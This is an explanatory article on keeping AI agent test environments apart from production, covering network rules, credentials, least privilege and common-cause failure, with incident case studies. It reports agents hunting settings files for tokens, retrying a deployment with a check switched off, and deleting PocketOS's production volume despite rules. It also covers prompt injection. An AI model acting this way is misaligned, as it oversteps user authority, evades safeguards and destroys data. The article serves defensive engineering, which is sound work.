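### Refusing connections by default

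Outbound access means the network connections that a program can open to systems outside its environment. A team can restrict it by blocking a list of forbidden addresses or by allowing only a list of permitted ones. A forbidden list is safe only if it names every live system, including those added later. If one is missing, a test could issue a real refund. A permitted list blocks new systems by default, and a missing entry only makes a test fail.

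METR's sandboxes start with no internet access. At the strict level, the person launching the evaluation names the hosts it may contact, such as the two sites that supply Python packages. The rules match each host's exact name and allow only the two standard channels for web traffic. The task's files can't add to the list, and if a task requests internet access when the launch settings allow none, the evaluation stops before any test begins. At the standard level, the task's author decides what access to allow. The difference matters when an evaluation includes dozens of tasks by different people, because the person launching it probably hasn't read each task's network settings.

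A developer can also remove a safe default by accident. When Inspect generates the configuration for a Docker sandbox, it switches the network off. If a developer supplies a configuration file, that file replaces the generated one, and Docker's default allows outbound internet access. So a developer who writes a file to give the sandbox more memory also connects it to the internet, unless the file repeats the line that switches the network off. The test will probably run as it did before, so nobody has a reason to check the network setting.

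Even a short list of permitted hosts may allow more than the team intended. A code-hosting site that lets an agent download a library may also let it publish files. METR notes that isolation limits where an agent can go but not what it does there, and recommends that a person review tool calls as they happen in high-risk runs.

### Connections through a shared service

An environment with no internet connection may still be able to contact a shared service that has one. Package stores are a common example. If a program in the sandbox requests a software library that the company's store doesn't have, the store downloads it from the internet and passes it on. An agent can therefore cause an outside connection and receive the result without the sandbox opening one itself. The risk depends on how much control the requester has over the store. One that serves a fixed collection adds little risk,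 but one that fetches whatever a program requests, or that an agent can take over, amounts to an internet connection. In 2026, an OpenAI evaluation reached real systems by a path that included a package store.

Other shared services can act as relays. A sandbox might send its logs to a collector, which passes errors to an alert service, which calls the engineer on duty. To find such chains, a team has to list every service the sandbox can contact, then every service those can contact, and so on until the list stops growing.

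The model's provider can also act as a relay. Some providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, and METR warns that a sandbox's network rules do not govern these tools. An agent in a sealed sandbox could ask the provider's search tool to read a web page and get the contents back in the model's reply. METR therefore advises that switching on such a tool be treated as granting network access. METR's platform can also block requests that use these tools, or that refer to an image by its web address, before they reach the provider. The error message omits the name of the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model under test may read it.

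The most reliable remedy is to make outside connections unnecessary. A team can collect the libraries and system images before the run, and Inspect has an option for offline machines that checks for every image at the start and stops if one is missing. When machines in a test need to communicate, such as a practice attacker and its target, an internal network can link them without an outside connection. If a test does need the internet, the team can still block its access to the rest of the company's systems. On METR's platform, for example, granting a sandbox internet access doesn't let it reach other sandboxes or the system that manages them.

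Some tests have to contact a service that also handles live business, such as a payment provider with a test mode. If test and live payments go to the same address, a network rule based on addresses can't allow one without allowing the other, so the tool's key determines whether real money moves.

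## Keeping test permissions apart from production permissions

Like most services, a payment provider that receives the shop's key first checks that the key is genuine and looks up whose it is. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call this step authentication and call the identity it establishes a principal. The provider then looks for a rule that lets this principal take this action on this object, such as one that lets the complaints desk refund orders under $100. If it finds none, it refuses the request. A credential's scope, meaning the actions and objects open to it, can be narrower than its owner's. For example, an employee who may issue refunds can create a key that only reads orders.

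The permission check does not cover the purpose of a request, so if a test script and a clerk use the same key, the provider can't distinguish a trial refund from a real one. Separating test and production permissions therefore requires different identities for each environment, and production rules that grant the test identities no permissions.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege for every program and user, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. In their example, an airline's reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. If the police ask the reservation agent for a list, he can't print one, so the request goes to a manager.

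Least privilege is harder to arrange for an AI agent because nobody knows in advance which steps it will take. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels for setting limits. For the shop's complaints agent, these are which tools it has, whether the current step needs the refund tool, which orders and amounts a refund may cover, how much of a customer's record it gets back, and how much authority it can pass to another agent. Tight limits will sometimes block legitimate work, so the paper recommends measuring wrong refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. The field has no agreed criteria for measuring these.

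Most identities have far more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used 1% of their permissions, and a count of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. A company may still need some permissions it rarely uses, such as one for restoring a backup once in three years, but rare needs can hardly explain the 99% that went unused.

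Agents also tend to use privileges they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could all do the job. Three of the six had more privilege than the task required, as a tool with access to a whole workspace would for a question about one calendar entry. Six models used one of these higher-privilege tools in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, and 64.9% for the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B.

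Errors made the choice of a higher-privilege tool more common. The researchers had the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 tasks, but after trying two lower-privilege tools in 35. Test environments produce many such errors, because a substitute service is missing or the network blocks a connection. An agent under test may therefore be especially likely to use a broad permission if it has one, though the rates could differ with real tools.

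### The confused deputy

Sometimes a program needs a permission for its job and then uses it for somebody else's purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to its own directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

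Hardy points out that the code for writing the output was originally correct. It became wrong when the compiler gained its own permission in addition to its user's, because the compiler could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two.

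Hardy's remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and lets its holder use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing records without already having one. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* describes a similar approach for an ordinary operating system, in which a launcher program opens the output file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name.

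Programs that connect test and production can also become confused deputies, as the shop's synchronisation job did when it repeated staging deletions in the live table.

An AI agent can become a confused deputy through prompt injection, in which it follows instructions contained in material it reads. For example, a customer's complaint might include a sentence telling the agent to refund every order, which it would do using the permissions the shop gave it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they don't distinguish instructions from data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of such attacks, since they can't rule them out. If a system can't tolerate the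 remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

### What an agent inherits from its user

A program has ambient authority when it can use a permission because of the account it runs under, without anyone granting it that permission for the task. An agent that a developer starts on her own laptop usually runs under her account, so it can open any file she can, use command-line sessions where she is already logged in, and read any keys in her settings files. Even if her task concerns only one staging table, an agent that connects to production with her credentials has her permissions there.

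A single credential can give an agent broad access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a developer who connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of access token that covers every code repository she can access. The agent gets about 40 tools that work in all of those repositories, including 16 that can write. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that agents typically have the same access to all their tools whether or not the task requires them. Part of the reason is that no developer writes an access policy for each task. Instead, a user describes the task in ordinary language and may know little about security.

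Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents from the company's internal log. One agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what its user had authorised.

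One remedy is to give the agent its own identity. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists reusing a person's credentials for an agent as a mistake, partly because nobody can then tell from the logs which of them acted. AWS also warns against letting an agent switch to a role meant for people. Even with its own identity, an agent can still use keys stored in files it can read, so it also needs a machine or sandbox without those files.

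### Separate accounts and the Midnight Blizzard intrusion

Companies can use separate cloud accounts for test and production. An identity in one account normally can't access the other until somebody grants it permission, so most mistakes in the test account affect only that account. AWS also lets administrators set maximum permissions for a whole account, which no grant inside the account can exceed.

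Each production permission granted to a test identity weakens the separation, and indirect grants are easy to miss. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this by asking whether a user called O'Hara can access a file. Answering that requires checking O'Hara's own permission, then whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. Similarly, a test identity that can't access any production records may still be able to give another identity access to them.

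On January 12, 2024, Microsoft detected an intrusion in which attackers moved from a test environment into its corporate environment. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) attributes it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers gained access to an account that required only a password, in an old test tenant, an area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and applications. They then took over an old test application that had elevated access to the corporate environment and used it to grant a role that opens mailboxes. They accessed the email accounts of some of Microsoft's senior leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024). Splunk's *Hunting M365 Invaders* notes that the application's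 exact permissions are not clear.

Microsoft wrote that if the same team set up such a tenant today, its policies would require a second proof of identity. This would make the account harder to enter, but the separation failed because a test application still had privileges in the corporate environment. Microsoft's advice to its customers addresses that problem more directly. It recommends auditing the privileges of every identity and looking more closely at those that nobody recognises or uses any more, which can include abandoned test applications.

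### Credentials for one environment and a short time

Credentials that work only in staging can't be used to change production, whoever finds them. A team can enforce this limit by giving each environment its own login service, so that production rejects staging credentials. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* recommends creating credentials specifically for testing, keeping them in a protected store and replacing them after each assessment.

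These measures restrict staging keys, but a production key still works if somebody pastes it into a staging settings file, perhaps because one test needs live exchange rates. Separate keys could not have helped the hosting company DigitalOcean once its test job had production credentials. Production systems can accept production keys only from production machines, so a key copied to a laptop won't work there. This check won't stop a production program that acts for the test, such as the shop's synchronisation job.

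Giving credentials short lifetimes limits the harm from forgotten keys. AWS warns that test credentials can end up in logs, test files and reports, but a token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a month-old log. Expiry does little against an agent that acts within seconds, as the one at PocketOS did, or one that can request a new token whenever the old one expires.

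Withdrawing a permission early works only if services check it again. To save time, a service may store its approval of an identity and skip the next check. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about this, because the service may keep allowing actions under a withdrawn permission.

### Reading, changing and deleting

Agents often need only read access to production, for example to find out why a customer's order failed. A team can make read-only access the default and require a separate grant for anything more. Private data can still leak, as it can from Replit's read-only replica, and if the readable files include a password, the agent may be able to use it to make changes.

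Somebody also has to set up the read-only role correctly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that had to provide read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

When an agent must make changes, the team can still withhold the right to delete. AWS describes a policy that lets agents read stored files but not delete them. An AWS-run server labels each request an agent makes through it, and the policy relies on that label to distinguish the agent's requests from a person's. An agent with a shell might bypass the server and send unlabeled requests to the storage service. AWS News' *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (2026) therefore recommends restricting general-purpose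 tools such as a shell.

An agent without deletion rights can still destroy data if it can overwrite a customer's name and address with blanks. Some tasks, such as removing duplicate customer records, require deletion. The team can limit the loss by delaying permanent deletion for a few days, provided the agent doesn't have permission to shorten the delay.

### Asking a person before each action

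Many coding agents ask their user to approve a command before running it. A careful user could notice the faulty duplicate rule even though the agent's permissions allow the deletion. But an agent may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon, and people stop reading the requests.

Anthropic's engineers reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or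 more earlier requests.

Anthropic published these results in support of auto mode, which replaces most requests to the user with an automated check by another model. According to the company, that check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no data of their own to lose, so developers protecting a real database might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them. The stakes stayed the same throughout a session, so the drop in refusals later on is better evidence that repeated requests wear down attention.

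Many users avoid permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may read one plan more carefully than the fiftieth individual request, which would favour asking them for fewer, larger decisions. But they may also reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design.

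In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Permissions limit the damage from a wrong approval, whether by a person or the check, because production rejects any command that the agent's identity lacks permission to run.

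### Promoting a change to production

An agent can work entirely in a test environment and still improve the live product if somebody else moves its changes into production, a step called promotion. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege applies here. A lock that needs two keys held by different people, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box, protects against a single accident or breach of trust. In software, a developer or agent without write access to production proposes a change, another person reviews it, and a release program with its own identity installs it.

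Requiring one party to write a change and another to approve it fails if the same party can do both. An author who can edit the review rules can remove the review requirement, and an agent that runs under a reviewer's login can approve its own work. If a developer has one agent write a change and another approve it, the change passes review without a second person looking at it. Teams may also let an engineer release alone in an emergency and forget to withdraw the exception. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with the check switched off.

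The release program can also become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. It needs wide permissions in production, and it will use them to install a harmful change that the reviewer missed. If it runs the tests included in a change under its production identity, the author's code gets production permissions before anyone has reviewed it. Tests therefore need a different identity from the one that installs the release.

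### The disputed Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS had an outage after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that AWS had not published its internal report and that the Financial Times based its story on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites the newspaper as reporting that Amazon's AI tools had an operator's permissions and that AWS did not require peer review until after the incidents.

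Amazon replied in a post the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says that no customers contacted it about the problem, and it calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length. It also calls the claim of a second outage affecting AWS "entirely false". PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reported that, according to an AWS spokesperson, Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action.

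Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error, but objects that an AI agent made this one. Both accounts point to permissions that were too broad, and Amazon says it now requires peer review for production access. The remaining dispute is whether the agent's autonomy contributed. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but without the internal report, outsiders can't judge whether one would have.

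## Why the controls fail together when one is skipped

According to the newspaper's account of the Kiro outage, the agent had an operator's permissions and nobody had to review its change. Gaps like these often occur together because the separations of data, tools and authority depend on one another, even though in principle all three must fail before a test can harm production. Giving up one separation can create a need to give up another. Several may rely on the same component. Each team may relax its own control because it trusts the others. And an agent that finds one route blocked may look for another.

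### How one gap creates a need for another

Suppose the online shop gives up data separation and copies real customer records into staging every night. If the program that copies them runs in staging, then staging needs a network route to the live database and a password for it. An agent working in staging can use the same route and, if it finds the password, the program's permissions. The records may also contain credentials, such as working keys to the accounting software that some customers have linked to the shop.

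The shop can avoid most of this by having production send the copy. A program in production extracts the records, masks them and writes them to a storage area between the two environments. Staging needs permission to read that storage area but not to log in to production. The masked copy still carries a privacy risk, but the tools and permissions can stay separate.

Giving up tool separation weakens the other two separations faster. Suppose the shop has no test version of its refund service, so a developer connects staging to the live one. The live service rejects staging keys, so the developer adds a live key. It also rejects refunds for orders that don't exist, so the developer adds real order numbers. Each step is a reasonable fix for the last error, but together they remove all three separations within an afternoon.

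Skipping authority separation does no immediate harm, as in the duplicate-records example. But if the shop uses one identity for both environments, that identity may have permission to edit network rules and settings files. An agent running under it could then open a route to production by itself and read and change live records.

### Shared components

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that disables several safeguards that people assumed were independent. Nuclear engineers plan for these failures because their plants rely on backup equipment. A risk-assessment handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, mentions a 1998 case at the Sequoyah plant, where pumps driven by electric motors and pumps driven by steam turbines both failed. Using two kinds of drive protects against a fault in either drive, but the fault was in the packing that sealed both kinds of pump.

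Controls in test environments can also fail together when they depend on a shared component. Suppose the shop's database, network controls and release program all look up permissions in one login service. An administrator who adds the test identity to the wrong group weakens all three boundaries at once, even though a diagram would show them as separate. If staging and production share a package store, production may later install a library that an agent altered from staging. Many teams also build both environments from the same configuration files, so one wrong line can open the same gap in both. Shared credentials played a part when an OpenAI evaluation reached real systems in 2026, and several AI laboratories used the same evaluation partner.

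### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose the shop has three controls, and each fails on 5% of the occasions when the shop needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same occasion is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

which is 0.0125%, or one occasion in 8,000.

The beta-factor model adds a shared cause. It splits each control's failures into those that affect that control alone and a share, called β (beta), that affect every control at once. If β is 10%, the chance that all three fail becomes

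(0.9 × 0.05)³ + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.51%, one occasion in 200. This is some 40 times higher than before, although each control is as reliable as it was.

Almost all of the 0.51% comes from the shared cause, so adding controls barely helps. A fourth control would divide the independent figure by 20 but lower the 0.51% only to 0.50%. Removing shared causes helps much more. With β at 1%, the chance that all three fail drops to 0.06%, which is still five times the independent figure.

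The model also affects what a team should do after finding one failed control. If failures are independent, the chance that the other two have also failed is 0.25%. If 10% of a control's failures come from a shared cause, that chance rises to about 10%, so the team has good reason to check the other controls immediately.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables either every control in the group or none, so it leaves out causes that disable two controls but not the third. It also assumes that every control has the same failure rate. According to the NRC, US nuclear plants have largely replaced it with more detailed models, but it can still be useful when data on shared failures are scarce. One replacement, the Multiple Greek Letter model, allows for partial failures. If half of the shared causes that disable two controls also disable the third, the chance that all three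 fail is about 0.28%, still 22 times what it would be if the controls failed independently.

The three separations may not belong in one group. The NRC advises analysts not to group equipment that differs enough to need separate failure data, though it acknowledges that this can understate the risk, because different machines may still share maintenance practices and surroundings. A masked database, a network rule and a password are very different, which suggests a low β, but the same few people may have set them all up through the same administrator account, which suggests a higher one. The 5% and 10% used here are assumed, so the result shows how much a small shared cause can matter and does not estimate how often real test environments fail.

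### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Controls may fail together even when different people built them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program for the same job. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. This method works only if the versions rarely produce the same wrong answer for the same input.

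Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would be expected to produce fewer than 130. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

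Programs from different universities failed together too, so shared teaching doesn't explain the result. The students seem to have made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

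The experiment used short programs, the longest about 1,000 lines, written for a single problem, and Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they defended the work against some supporters of N-version programming. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, where software must be extremely reliable, experiments can't establish that versions fail independently, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

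The comparison with test environments is loose because all 27 programs did the same job, whereas a network rule and a password do different jobs and probably share fewer mistakes. But people who work separately can still share a false belief. If the shop's database, network and login teams all think somebody switched off an old staging server years ago, none of them will protect it. A team therefore has to show that its controls are independent, for example by tracing which accounts, services and people each one depends on.

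### Relying on the other controls

Believing that controls are independent can also lead people to accept less reliable ones. Knight and Leveson cite an argument that each version in an N-version system need not be as reliable as a program running alone, because the vote would correct its errors. Someone had suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

Separate teams at the shop could reason in the same way. The network team leaves a route open from staging to the live database because staging passwords don't work there. The team that manages passwords lets a developer keep a production password in staging because it believes no route exists. The database team doesn't mask the staging records because it thinks the network team has isolated staging. Each team's decision would be defensible if its assumption about the others were true, but together the decisions leave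 the live database accessible from staging.

Carelessness can do a lot of harm even if the controls fail independently. If each control's failure rate rises from 5% to 20%, the chance that all three fail rises from 0.0125% to 0.8%, a 64-fold increase. Three carelessly run controls are still better than one carefully run control that fails 5% of the time, until each of the three fails about 37% of the time.

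### An agent that keeps looking

The arithmetic so far assumes one attempt per occasion, but an agent may make many. Suppose staging contains 20 files, each with a 1% chance of holding a working production key. A script that reads one file has a 1% chance of finding a key. An agent that hits a login error and searches all 20 has an 18% chance, if the files are independent.

Because agents search for a route that works, the weakest control also matters more than the average one. A strong control on one route can send an agent towards a weak control on another. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, some agents that could not empty a table deleted its rows instead.

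Separation can prompt an agent to search for credentials even when it works correctly. If production rejects a staging password, the agent may look for one that works so that it can finish its task. Teams that add one strict control to an otherwise loose test environment may therefore see more attempts to get round it. This is a reason to remove stray keys before tightening the login rules, since the keys will be more useful to the agent afterwards.

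### PocketOS, step by step

The PocketOS deletion involved all four kinds of dependence. It happened on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The two main accounts come from the parties involved. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway, the hosting company, replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

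The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it hit a credential mismatch and, by Crane's account, decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage. Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited unrequested destructive actions. Crane writes that "both safeguards failed simultaneously". One misjudgement was enough to defeat both because they were text instructions to the same model. A technical block on deletion requests from the agent would have prevented this deletion whatever the model decided.

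The agent then found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for its services. A legitimate need can therefore put a live credential within an agent's reach. A sandbox containing only the files for the staging task would have kept the agent from finding the token.

The token could do far more than manage web addresses. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that it was too broad, but they disagree about whether Railway offered narrower ones. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of what the token could do, that its tokens could not be limited by action or environment, and that he would never have stored this one had he known. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that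 the easiest option gave too much access.

A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion, because Railway would have rejected it for a production volume. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage web addresses in production, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the volume. Abdelwahab describes most of Railway's narrower tokens by the area they cover, not the actions they permit. Tokens limited to particular actions, which Crane requested, would address that problem.

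Next, Railway carried out the request at once. When someone deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could undo the deletion during that time. Requests sent by a program had no such delay. Abdelwahab explains that automated release tools had long relied on the service to carry out authenticated requests. If the delay had also applied to requests from programs, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion. Railway has since added the delay for those requests.

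Finally, the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with the database. According to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane says the latest copy he could restore was three months old. A recent copy stored with another company, or in another account that the token couldn't change, would have let PocketOS restore most of its data itself.

It is less clear why the agent chose this volume. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis, which isn't wholly reliable. Railway confirmed the token's permissions and the missing delay, so those facts don't depend on the agent's explanation.

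### What PocketOS got back

PocketOS seems to have recovered everything. Railway keeps a second set of backups at another site for disasters such as hardware failure, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post on April 27, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". These accounts all come from the two companies or rely on their statements, and neither company published an independent check.

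Some records of the incident still give a different impression. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in a public database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". That matches what Crane knew when he wrote his first post.

The interruption still did harm. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in. If so, PocketOS spent most of the outage waiting to learn whether a usable copy existed.

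The recovery also depended on how the agent had deleted the data. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the whole volume, and Railway had a snapshot for that kind of event. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally deleted live records with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios". If the PocketOS agent had used the database's own delete command, Railway might not have been able to recover the data.

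A later case ended worse. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook production for a test environment and destroyed a database, and that backups restored only part of the data. Antipov also blames unrestricted permissions.

### When one boundary is enough

The PocketOS case can also be read as evidence against the idea that skipping one control defeats the others. A block on deletion requests, a sandbox without the token, a token that did not work in production or a delay before erasure would each have prevented the loss of the live database, even with every other gap open. A separate backup would have limited the damage. Harm in production requires an unblocked route, so one sound boundary is enough to prevent it. When agents in the experiments by Kaya and colleagues tried to use other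 identities, the databases rejected every attempt, and no further control was necessary.

The controls therefore tend to fail together, but they do not always do so. A shop can leave real tools in staging and still avoid issuing real refunds during tests if the live service rejects every credential available there. Because of the dependencies described above, that protection may not last. If the developer responds to the rejection by adding a live key, tests can issue real refunds. The five protections missing at PocketOS were also connected. The breadth of the token, the missing delay and the location of the ordinary backups all depended partly on how one supplier had designed its service.

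One very good control can also be better than several mediocre ones. A single boundary that failed in 0.1% of cases would fail about a fifth as often as the three controls with a shared cause, which all fail together in 0.51% of cases. But such a low failure rate is hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that a control fails in no more than 0.1% of cases, a team would need about 3,000 representative tests in a row without a failure. Repeating one command 3,000 times would not be enough, because an agent may try something else. A simple boundary is easier to verify. If the test machine has no network connection of any kind, an engineer can check this directly instead of estimating how often the boundary will hold.

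Even a perfect boundary prevents only the harms that require crossing it. If production rejects every test credential, an agent in staging can still read real customer records that were copied there, and the shop's synchronisation job can still carry deletions into the live table. Cutting off network access stops the agent from sending the records elsewhere, but it can still show them to a developer who has no right to see them. Before relying on one boundary, a team has to identify the harm it is meant to stop and look for ways to cause that harm without crossing it.

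Cases where a boundary held are harder to learn from because they rarely produce a detailed account. Waqas (2026), in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*, reports a possible example from November. An engineer at Railway admitted testing AI agents on a competitor, Primcloud, whose founder said the agents had looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network. No data was lost, but this alone doesn't show whether one strong control stopped the agents, several did, or the agents gave up.

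## Evidence from software operations on whether separation limits damage

Nobody seems to have published a controlled or comparative study of how much separation limits damage, perhaps because few companies would agree to leave a live database open to test scripts. Such a study would compare how often testing mistakes damaged production at similar companies with and without separate test environments, ideally choosing at random which companies separate. The public evidence consists mainly of operators' accounts of single incidents, along with an estimate from Google and some surveys.

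Laboratory work comes closest to an experiment. Kaya and colleagues tried similar tasks on databases with different protections to see which protection stopped a deletion. Such trials can show how a control behaves, but not how often companies make these mistakes or what they cost.

### Unseen successes and hindsight

The biggest gap in the operators' accounts is that they leave out the cases where separation worked. An engineer who deletes every table in staging rebuilds them within the hour, and nobody outside the team hears about it. Suppose test scripts make 1,000 destructive mistakes in a year. Separation contains 990 of them, the other ten damage production, and five of the affected companies publish an account. Readers would see the same five accounts if there had been only 100 mistakes and separation had contained 90, although its failure rate would then have been 10% instead of 1%.

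One exception comes from mybinder.org, a service that runs people's code in a web browser. In January 2018, its team tried to install a new version in staging and got an error, partly because of confusion about which version identifier to use. The team's report, *2018-01-04, Failed deploy to staging* (2018), records no loss of production service and credits the practice of releasing to staging first. The success is modest because the fault was a failed installation rather than a destructive command, and it might have done little harm in production either.

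Companies that separate test environments from production well probably also review changes more carefully and test their backups, so a lower rate of damage among them could have several causes. A comparison could also understate the benefit of separation, because companies often tighten it after a disaster, and a survey might find that the companies with the strictest separation have had the worst incidents.

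Hindsight affects postmortems, the accounts that operators write after an incident, because the writer already knows which step caused the damage and can easily name a control that would have stopped it. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a settings change that took YouTube down for 13 minutes and says that a staged release, which sends a change to a small part of production first, could have limited the outage. That is plausible, but nobody can rerun the incident to check. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* argues that every reliability mechanism only improves the odds, but that engineers tend to treat one as a definite answer to a class of problem and ask how many past incidents it would have prevented. That question leaves out any new incidents the mechanism might cause.

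### Tests that ran against production

In November 2010, a configuration error caused GitHub, which hosts software code, to run its test suite against its production database. The suite deleted and rebuilt its database before every run, which is good practice because it keeps one run from affecting the next. In this case, it deleted and rebuilt the live database.

Staff began restoring the latest backup, but a very large table of user activity slowed them down, so they left it out and planned to restore it gradually over the following days. GitHub's *Today's Outage* warned that some changes made after the backup might be lost. The company's first planned remedy was to prevent the test machine from reaching the production machines. This tool separation would work even if somebody repeated the configuration error.

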